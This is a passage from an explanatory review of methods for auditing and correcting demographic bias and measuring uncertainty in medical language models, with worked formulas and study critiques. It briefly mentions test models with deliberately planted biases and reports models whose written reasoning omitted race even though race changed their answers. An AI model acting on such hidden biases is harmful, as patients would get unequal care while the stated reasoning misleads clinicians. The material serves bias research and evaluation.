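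Part of the explanation may be that models confuse how much more common a disease is in a group with that group's share of patients. If a disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 14% of the population, the group accounts for 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.86) = 25% of patients. A model that always picks a patient from that group because the disease is more common there would make the share 100%, which is 75 points too high. In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning cited such associations between disease and group when choosing the patient but gave no figures. The sample is small, but extra reasoning of this kind could make the skew worse.

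Each of these vignettes is realistic, since Black patients do get sarcoidosis, but the harm comes from the set as a whole. A student who learns from a hundred such cases may be slow to recognise the disease in a white patient, and a program trained on them may be too.

The test does not show that the model would misdiagnose anyone, because describing a patient with a given disease is a different task from diagnosing a given patient. Docking and colleagues call for research on whether bias in the first task leads to bias in the second. The result also depends on good figures for the real patients.

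Invalid output can make a biased model look fair. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven open models by having them generate synthetic health records for 20 diseases. Most models misstated the balance of men and women for 17 or 18 of the diseases. The usual exceptions were pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer. Yi-6B and Qwen-1.8B appeared less biased, mainly because they produced so many invalid records. Auditors should therefore report how many outputs they discarded.

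### Guessing a patient's sex

In February 2026, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested what models assume when a case does not give the patient's sex. Clinicians wrote 50 vignettes in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models had to answer "male" or "female", ten times for each vignette. The team then repeated the test with a third option, to abstain. These are the results at a temperature of 0.5:

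| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

All four models called every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one vignette, repeated ten times.

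The forced guesses are poor evidence that the models exaggerate a stereotype. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real differences between the sexes can't explain the pattern, because depression, for example, is only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, and a model that reflected this would sometimes answer "male". But the prompt asked for a guess, and the best guess is always the more common sex. If two thirds of patients are women, always guessing "female" is right 67% of the time, while guessing "female" two thirds of the time is right only 56% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓).

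The abstention results are more useful because they show that most of the guessing stopped when the prompt allowed another answer. A medical product should therefore always allow "unknown". Even with that option, DeepSeek-chat assigned a sex in 42% of cases where nothing called for one. If an assistant enters that guess in a patient's record, later decisions may depend on it.

In a third experiment, the team stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. At a temperature of 0.5, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases. The team didn't measure how often two lists for the same sex differed. Chance probably explains a good part of the difference, because for GPT-4o mini the average overlap between the lists (1 means identical sets of diagnoses) fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.

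### Different reasons for the same answer

A model might diagnose asthma in a man and a woman alike, but mention anxiety only in the woman's explanation. A doctor who reads both the diagnosis and the explanation could then treat her differently. To look for this, auditors collect the explanations for matched patients and measure how similar they are. A separate program turns each explanation into a list of numbers, u or v, that represents its meaning, and the similarity is

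cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where values near 1 indicate nearly the same meaning.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4.1's explanations when the pronouns in a question changed. They started with 2,000 medical questions on which physicians had marked the decisive clinical details. They made versions with the original pronouns, with "he" and "she" swapped, and with "they", and also removed one clinical detail at a time, which produced about 23,000 texts for each set of pronouns. The average similarity between explanations was 0.84 to 0.86. In the least similar 5% of pairs, it was below roughly 0.73 to 0.75, depending on the comparison.

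The team then read a sample of pairs near that 5% mark. In some, the model stressed a different symptom, reordered the possible diagnoses or steps, or left out part of the treatment. In others, only the tone changed.

It is unclear whether pronouns caused these differences, because the study did not repeat any question with the same pronouns. Two explanations of an unchanged case might also have a similarity score of 0.85. The averages also could not show which sex got the worse explanation, because the "original" pronouns were male in some questions and female in others. Similarity scores can also miss the most important differences, since "give aspirin" and "do not give aspirin" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings.

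A second approach is to look for stereotypes directly in the models' explanations. In their September 2026 study, Purkayastha and colleagues added patients' race and sex to exam questions. They had GPT-4o mini compare each explanation with the one for the unlabelled patient and flag unsupported assumptions. It raised 3,128 flags in 5,400 comparisons. MedGemma 27B changed its answers least often of the six models but averaged 3.7 flags for every six labelled versions of a question, so it appears to have given stereotyped reasons for fairly stable answers.

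The flags may not indicate bias, though. The judge flagged 58% of all comparisons but put most of the flags in a catch-all "Other" category, and no clinician checked them. In one flagged case, the software had pasted the new identity in front of the old one, so the text began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma changed its answer to a tumour, and the judge flagged a possible stereotype about white men, but the patient's unclear identity seems at least as likely a cause. The auditor should also have the judge compare pairs of explanations in which neither patient has a label, and subtract that flag rate from the original rate.

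Even a perfect judge would assess only what the model writes, and a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. This is one reason some researchers look for bias inside the model instead.

### Summaries of real care notes

These models are often used to write summaries, and a biased summary can mislead a reader who never sees the original notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared how two open models summarised real case notes for men and women. Llama 3 showed no measurable difference. Google's Gemma wrote more negatively about men and mentioned their physical and mental health more often. For example, it would say that a man was "unable to do this" but that a woman "requires assistance".

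Gemma's summaries were harsher in tone about men, but women could receive less care if their summaries play down their health problems, because services allocate care according to need. That would depend on how care workers use the summaries, which this comparison did not test.

Older results also show that tone is a poor measure by itself. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation for Healthcare-Related Tasks*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write patient instructions from 100 real HIV consultations, changing only race or ethnicity. Average positivity was 0.14 or 0.15 for every group. This rules out a large difference in tone, but one group's instructions could still lack a warning or a test. In the GPT-3.5 reports that included the invented safari, *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* found bias in how the model restated the patient's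 own information in 16 of 200 cases. Auditors of summaries should therefore list the important facts in the notes and check which ones the model omits, softens or invents for each group.

### Do word associations predict clinical choices?

Psychologists use association tests to look for attitudes that people do not state openly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for language models. The model gets a list of words such as "reliable" and "resistant" and has to assign each one to one of two groups. The score is

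bias = (share of positive words given to group A) + (share of negative words given to group B) − 1

If a model assigns 4 of 5 positive words to white patients and 3 of 5 negative words to Black patients, its score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Random assignment gives 0 on average, and a perfect match with the stereotype gives 1.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the test on ten models in mid-2025, with 24 sets of medical groups and words. The average score was 0.38. GPT-4o scored 0.997 when it divided words about following medical advice between white and Black patients, but the prompt does not let a model say that the words fit neither group.

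An association matters clinically only if it affects what the model recommends. The paper's abstract states that stronger associations "significantly predicted discriminatory choices", but its results show the reverse. For DeepSeek-Chat, the odds ratio was below 1 in every category of bias, including 0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race. If a model with an association score of 0 made the stereotyped choice half the time, the odds ratio for race implies that a model with a score of 1 would make it 14% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the inverse relationship in the text and suggest that obvious bias triggers the models' safety training. A variable coded in reverse in the analysis could produce the same pattern.

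The averages don't support the abstract either. Income and social class had one of the strongest associations (0.56) but the weakest bias in decisions (0.12), while religion had a weak association (0.18) but the strongest bias (0.40).

Most of these "decisions" were also very different from clinical ones. In one, the model writes short profiles of a white patient and a Black patient, then has to label one "adherent" and the other "resistant". In a supplementary check, the team changed demographic labels in real case reports and found biased shifts in 90% of GPT-4o's recommendations. This check is closer to clinical practice, but it is an identity swap and doesn't need an association score. For now, a high association score is a reason to test a model's recommendations, but it isn't evidence that they are biased.

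### Misleading statements in exam questions

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, built BiasMedQA to test for cognitive biases. They took 1,273 MedQA questions and added one sentence to each that favoured a wrong answer, X. They had seven such sentences:

- You recently diagnosed a similar patient with X (recency bias).
- You are initially confident that the answer is X (confirmation bias).
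- Doctors most often diagnose this as X (frequency bias).
- Your hospital has used X for ten years (status quo bias).
- The patient is convinced that the answer is X (self-diagnosis bias).
- Most of your colleagues believe that the answer is X (false consensus bias).
- In the patient's culture, people commonly treat X with herbal remedies (cultural bias).

Each model had to reply with a single letter. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the unedited questions correctly, 67.9% with the sentence about a recent patient and 62.7% with the one about what doctors most often diagnose. The sentence about its own supposed initial confidence made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 was much easier to mislead. Its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.9%, about the level of random guessing, when the added sentence said that colleagues supposedly favoured the wrong answer. That sentence also reduced accuracy the most across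 the six models.

These sentences affect some newer models much less. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) ran BiasMedQA on eight models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, lost only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on average, while DeepSeek V3 lost up to 25 points. Because o4-mini was the only reasoning model in the test, the results can't establish that reasoning made the difference. *HALF* also gave the tiny Llama 3.2 3B the same fairness score on this benchmark as Claude Sonnet 4 (0.61). A weak model has less accuracy to lose, so auditors should report accuracy on the unedited questions next to the drop. All eight models are now old, and the result for o4-mini may not hold for its successors.

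The wording of a wrong opinion also seems to matter. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when someone else's wrong opinion sounded certain, and recommends hedged language in prompts. True information can also mislead models. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that when triage information arrives in steps, models give too much weight to the patient's first complaint. ChatGPT Health may have a related problem, since its answers changed after a relative played down the symptoms.

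BiasMedQA has two weaknesses. Some of its sentences fit badly, since a hospital can use a drug for ten years but cannot use a diagnosis, and an odd sentence might lower accuracy merely by being confusing. More importantly, listening to colleagues isn't always a bias. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and then learns that its colleagues favour B. If those colleagues are right 80% of the time, the probability of B rises to

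(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

and the model should switch. In BiasMedQA the colleagues are always wrong, so a model that sensibly weighs their opinion loses marks, and one that ignores everybody does best. A hospital would not want the second model, because a nurse who says that a patient looks septic is often right.

A better test would run each question four times: unedited, with a colleague's opinion favouring the wrong answer, with one favouring the right answer, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a baseline. A good model should answer more accurately when the colleague is right, and should keep its answer when the colleague is wrong and the clinical evidence is strong.

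## Tracing a bias inside the model, correcting it and testing again

Every test so far compares a model's answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can also check whether the numbers it computes on the way to an answer encode the patient's race or sex, and whether changing those numbers changes the answer. They hope that knowing where a bias arises will make it easier to remove.

### Copying a value from one run into another

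A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer builds on. Activation patching tests what a particular set of activations does:

1. Run the model on a short source text, such as "The patient is Male", and save the activations for "Male" at one layer.
2. Run it on the text of interest, such as a request to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, and record the probability that it gives the gender as "Male".
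3. Run the request again, but overwrite the activations of one token at that layer with the saved ones.
4. Record the new probability.
5. Repeat for other tokens and layers. A large change shows where the model holds information about sex that can affect what it writes.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They scored each copy by

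rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the copy and p* the probability after it. If the probability rises from 6% to 90%, the score is 0.84 / 0.94 = 0.89.

Without intervention, the model made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, compared with about 76% in reality. Information about sex was concentrated in layer 18, a middle layer, at the last part of the disease's name. Copying the "Male" activations there had little effect at their original strength, but doubling them made every patient a man. In the published example, the medical history stayed almost the same. Activations from the word "prostate" worked too. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 ordinary sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model seems to represent sex similarly inside and outside medicine.

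Information about race was more spread out in the model than information about sex. Copying had some effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but less than it did for sex. It worked better when the team overwrote several neighbouring layers at once.

The team then took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. To test for sex bias, they removed the words that revealed the patient's sex and patched in "Male" or "Female". The model's answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. Patching in race gave a gap of 8.3 points between Black and white patients, though the gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. Writing the patient's sex or race in the prompt gave gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points in the same directions, so an ordinary identity swap would have found both biases with much less work.

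### Splitting activations into readable features

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent many concepts as overlapping patterns of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite the activations h as a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it:

h ≈ Wz + b

Training determines the values of W and b. Each entry in z is a feature, which ideally rises above zero only when the text involves one recognisable thing. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, but these labels can be misleading. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

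Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, searched two Gemma 2 models for the features that best predicted whether a discharge summary was for a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In the larger model, the best feature was stronger in a Black patient's summary than in a white patient's 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the smaller model, the best feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, and the larger model's feature had similar associations.

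Ahsan and Wallace then turned this feature up while each model judged whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning, so a clinician reading it would not have known that race had affected the answers.

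Those increases probably overstate what happens with a real note. The team chose how far to turn up the feature partly based on how many "yes" answers that produced. The feature also responds to violence and arrests, so turning it up may have added those ideas as well as race.

Suppressing the feature worked fairly well when the models generated patient cases. It cut the share of Black patients in generated cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it only to 64%.

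On more realistic tasks, suppressing race-related features barely reduced the bias. In one, the larger model read a real hospital summary and judged whether the patient was at risk of fibroids (growths in the womb). Calling the patient Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.51, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 62%. Setting nine race-related features to zero lowered this only to about 61%. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of five tasks. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

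Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical content in real notes than in invented ones. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a similar entanglement in three other small open models, where the neurons that responded to race also responded to countries, languages and surnames. Reversing these neurons' effect left substantial bias. A survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), also describes race as more scattered inside models than gender.

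### The limits of looking inside

Finding a patient's race encoded in a model's activations does not prove that its answers depend on race. Patching and steering provide stronger evidence, because researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the answers. But those changes may never occur with real patients, so the results don't show how often a hospital's own patients would get a biased answer.

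A search that finds no bias is also hard to interpret, because the method may have missed one. One way to check a method is to test it on a model with a known bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases, including one that diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the clinical evidence. If a method misses a bias this crude, it will probably miss subtler ones too.

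The main obstacle for most hospitals is that these methods read and overwrite a model's activations while it runs, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not let customers do. The companies could run the tests themselves, but outside auditors can only compare the models' answers. The open models in these studies are also far smaller than current commercial models, which may represent race and sex differently.

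### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

The cheapest correction is an extra sentence in the prompt. In late 2025, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested a sentence they call an "inoculation". It asks the model to consider what would happen if the irrelevant facts were different, and then to answer without them. They wrote one epilepsy case about diagnosis and one about treatment, each in two versions. In the diagnosis case, one patient is a male banker from Texas, and the other is an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes who "smells terrible". Both have the same seizures, and the right answer for both is epilepsy. Six models answered each version ten times with the sentence and ten times without it, for 480 answers in total. This table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses:

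| Model | Banker, before | Poor woman, before | Banker, after | Poor woman, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| All six | 58 | 13 | 68 | 42 |

On average the gap fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 36% to 55%. In the treatment case, the gap fell from 25 to 8 points and accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

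The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The sentence fixed the problem in Gemini and GPT-5.2 but made it worse in Claude Sonnet. The results for Kimi and Grok show that the gap alone is a misleading measure of improvement. Kimi's gap grew from 40 to 50 points, although both patients got better answers. Grok's gap shrank from 60 to 10 points, but its average accuracy halved, from 30% to 15%.

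The study is small, with one case per task. Even a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 30%. The patients differ in sex, origin, work and dress at once, so nobody can tell which detail mattered. Accuracy also rose for the banker, which suggests some of the benefit came from asking the model to think again. A neutral instruction of the same length would have tested that.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran a far larger test. They took 9,346 records from a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and made a second version of each with the patient's sex and name swapped. Five models assigned each version a level of urgency from 1 to 5 under four prompts. This table shows how often the level differed between the two versions:

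| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Name, sex and age removed | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 57.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% |

Once name, sex, age and gendered pronouns are removed, the two versions of a record should be identical. The flip rates for that prompt therefore show how often a model changes its answer to the same question. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron did so about as often as after a sex swap, or more often, so most of their flips under the ordinary prompt were probably noise. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

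DeepSeek was still biased, because under the ordinary prompt it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man. For chest pain, 91 flips were against women and 10 were against men. Telling the model to ignore demographics only lowered the overall ratio to 2.12, while removing the demographic details brought it to 1.00.

Young and Matthews conclude that the fairness instruction made Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano more sensitive to gender, but it may only have made their answers less consistent. Repeating unchanged records under the same instruction would have shown which explanation was right. With GPT-4.1 Nano, however, the ratio also moved from 1.11 to 0.80, so the instruction seems to have biased that model against men.

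Removing the details reduced the models' agreement with the nurses' original ratings. Weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, fell slightly for Gemini, from 0.60 to 0.58, and more for DeepSeek, from 0.54 to 0.45. Part of this drop probably came from removing age, which matters in triage. Removing the details also leaves indirect clues in place, as the earlier test by Gourabathina and colleagues showed.

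Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement in all five models. Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, and its kappa fell to 0.01. Its flips were then perfectly balanced between men and women, but only because nearly every patient got the same answer.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The team gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases, each in eight versions that combined four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. They compared a basic prompt, a request to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and a request to think step by step. None of the prompts told the model to ignore race or sex. With the basic prompt, there were ten significant differences between groups,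 compared with four for the repeated diagnosis and none for step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts.

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, but the evidence for this is weak. They made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing and found 14 significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce. Many of the comparisons share the same patients, so chance findings tend to cluster, which could explain the drop from ten significant results to none. With text descriptions of the images, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every combination of race, sex and prompt, so there was very little bias for any prompt to remove.

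### Side effects of fairness prompts

Fairness instructions can also change answers in unintended ways. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), telling two models to ignore race and gender reduced the gaps between groups, but it moved their answers further from those they gave when the prompt left out race and gender. The models seem to be poor at predicting how they would answer without that information.

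*Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts meant to promote equity led medical models to assign patients a race or social background that was not in the case. Across 47 models, a small but consistent share of these additions turned a right answer into a wrong one.

If a detail is irrelevant to the question, deleting it from the input is therefore safer than telling the model to ignore it. This is practical for a narrow task such as triage, but with a general chatbot, there is no way to know in advance which details will be relevant to a patient's next question.

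### Training the bias out

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The largest improvement comes from the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, although they trained for accuracy and not specifically for fairness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 vignettes. Adding lines about the patient's background or circumstances changed 16.0% of the model's answers before fine-tuning and 5.3% after. The model also responded more to danger signs such as severe pain, which moved 90% of cases to a more urgent level, up from 64%.

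One effect got worse after training. When the added line said that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, the original model lowered the urgency in 7.1% of cases and the trained model in 10.5%, although arriving at a busy time does not make a child less ill.

In an older experiment, reported in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) trained GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples balanced by gender and ethnicity. The accuracy gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points, but the gap between the best and worst ethnic groups grew from 6.0 to 7.9 points. Accuracy for Black patients went from 2.5 points above that for patients of unstated ethnicity to 2.4 points below it. The study gives no confidence intervals for these differences, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

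Training can also target the internal values directly, as FairLLaVA does for X-ray reports. Bhosale and colleagues found that it narrowed the gaps between matched patients by age, sex and race. Cleaning the training text may not be enough. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) found that 21 of 32 significant group differences in ClinicalBERT, a much older model, ran opposite to the pattern in its training notes.

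### How to test again

A correction is a change to the model or its prompt, so the auditor has to repeat the whole test:

1. **Use new cases.** The cases that helped to choose a correction will make it look better than it is. Aljohani and colleagues tested their trained model on 245 handbook-style vignettes as an outside check, but its training data also included 245 handbook-style vignettes. If these are the same ones, the good result on them means little.
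2. **Keep the same thresholds.** The auditor should write down the acceptable flip rate and net shift before the first test. Young and Matthews did set thresholds in advance, but changed their criterion for a successful correction after seeing two models, because the original measure was already within its limit. They say so openly, which lets readers judge the change.
3. **Check that justified differences survive.** The new test should include cases where the answer ought to change with the patient's sex or age, such as prescribing in pregnancy, and cases with added danger signs.
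4. **Look at other groups and other tasks.** In the test by Tsintsiper and colleagues, the option to abstain reduced the guessing of patients' sex but did not remove the differences in diagnosis.
5. **Report each group's results before and after.** A gap can close because one group's care gets worse.

In an invented example of the last problem, a triage model faces 100 emergencies in men and 100 in women. The hospital tries two corrections:

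| Version | Men sent to emergency care | Women sent to emergency care | Gap | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 80 | 15 points | 25 |
| Correction A | 82 | 81 | 1 point | 37 |
| Correction B | 95 | 90 | 5 points | 15 |

Correction A almost closes the gap, but by missing 13 more emergencies in men while catching only one more in women. It would still get a higher equity-scaled score than the original (0.81 against 0.76). Correction B leaves a larger gap, but it catches ten more emergencies in women and misses no more in men. The hospital should choose B, provided that B does not send many more healthy people to the emergency department, and then keep working on the remaining gap.

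The hospital could have ruled out correction A by setting a limit, before the re-test, on how much the rate of missed emergencies may rise in any group, say 2 percentage points. It would then reject any correction that exceeds the limit, however small the remaining gap. Detecting such a small increase takes far more than 100 cases per group. The hospital also has to repeat the test whenever the company updates the model or someone edits the prompt, and keep monitoring the system in use.

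## Getting an uncertainty score from a model

Even a model that treats every group alike gets some answers wrong, and its average error rate does not show which ones. A confidence score rates each answer individually, so that a clinician or software can decide which answers to check. An uncertainty score uses the opposite scale, with higher numbers for more doubtful answers.

The methods differ in what they use from the model (its text, its token probabilities or its internal values) and in how many times they run it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts several dozen of them roughly this way.

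### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its own confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to choose the letter of the right answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to a single call.

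The scores barely vary. All nine models, including GPT-4o, typically gave scores above 80, in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. GPT-3.5's typical score was 100. The model produces the score the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often such answers are right. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) describes prompts that ask for several guesses with a confidence for each, or for a confidence at every step.

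Training can supply the missing tie. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a small version of MedGemma to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each chest X-ray report. If p is that confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and s is the report's measured quality on the same scale, the reward is proportional to

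s · ln p + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p)

Under this rule, a model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose answers of some kind are right 70% of the time, so that s is 1 for seven in ten and 0 for the rest. A model that writes 70% earns −0.61 on average, while one that writes 95% earns −0.93 because the rule penalizes confident errors heavily. The team applied the training only to the confidence number so that the reports themselves would not change. But asking for the number had already made the reports slightly worse, lowering their GREEN score from 0.283 to 0.257.

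### Reading the probability of the chosen option

If the answer is one letter from a list, its token probability can serve as the confidence score. Many interfaces return the logarithm of the probability, so a value of −0.22 means e^−0.22, or 80%. Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not options at all, and dividing by the total for the options corrects for that:

confidence in B = P(B) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

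Bentegeac and colleagues skipped this correction to keep the method simple. The method takes only one call to the model, but the company has to return the probabilities. Claude and Gemini did not return them in 2024, so the team had to leave those models out. In all nine models tested, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did, although it was still too high on average.

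For a written answer, the equivalent is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × ...

Long answers then look doubtful merely because they are long. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 35% and a 50-token answer 0.5%. The usual remedy is perplexity, which averages over the L tokens:

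perplexity = exp[−(1/L) · Σ ln P(token)]

Both answers now score 1.11, where 1 would mean complete certainty. Averaging does not solve the other problem, which is that the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer.

### Asking several times

Repeated sampling avoids token probabilities altogether. The tester asks the same question K times, often ten, at a temperature well above zero and calculates

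agreement = (number of answers that match the most common one) / K

Measuring agreement across K answers needs only the model's text output, but it takes K calls. In the unclear chest-pain case at the start, 11 of the 20 answers for the man were "go now", so the agreement was 55%.

Agreement between answers is an unreliable measure of certainty when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens whenever all the samples share a misleading prompt or a missing piece of evidence. If a note opens with the husband's view that the symptoms are just stress, all ten answers may be biased in the same direction, so a biased answer can get a perfect score.

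Their alternative reverses the question. For each possible diagnosis, the model writes many descriptions of patients who have it, and a separate program measures how close each one is to the real case. Then

P(diagnosis | case) ∝ P(diagnosis beforehand) × (share of its descriptions that are close to the case)

Suppose 40% of the descriptions generated for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) are close to the real patient's, compared with 10% of those for pneumonia. If the two diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of embolism is 80%. If a clinician knows that pneumonia is nine times as common in this clinic, the probability of embolism falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 31%. No other method described here lets a doctor add that knowledge directly. But this method needs a fixed list of diagnoses and many simulated patients, and any stereotypes the model has learned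 about a disease will appear in its descriptions.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers works when the answers are letters but not when they are sentences, since "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" are different strings with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) introduced a version that handles free text. It targets what the paper calls confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model may name the correct mutant form in one run and a similar, incorrect one in another.

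The procedure has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the question ten times at a temperature of 1. One more answer, at 0.1, serves as the model's best answer.
2. **Group.** Start a group with the first answer. Compare each later answer with one member of each existing group. It joins if each of the two entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other, given the question. If it fits no group, it starts a new one. A language model can make these comparisons.
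3. **Sum.** Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, and divide by the total for all the sampled answers.
4. **Calculate the entropy.**

P(c) = Σ P(answers in c) / Σ P(all sampled answers)

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

The entailment has to run both ways because "pulmonary embolism" entails "a problem with the lungs", but not the reverse. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues average each answer's log-probability over its length before step 3. If the company returns no probabilities, P(c) is the share of answers in the group, which they found works about as well.

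Suppose a model gives ten answers about a breathless patient, six for pulmonary embolism, three for pneumonia and one for pericarditis (inflammation around the heart). Using shares, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would also give 2.30, even if they all meant pulmonary embolism.

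Entropy also measures how the answers other than the most common one are split, which agreement does not. Ten answers split six and four have an agreement of 60%, as do ten split six, one, one, one and one, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23.

Now suppose the patient has a torn aorta and all ten answers say pulmonary embolism. There is one group with a probability of 1, so the score is −1 · ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten answers had been right. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover systematic errors. *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, 2024) describes this as a particular weakness in medicine, where a model can often make up false information with high confidence.

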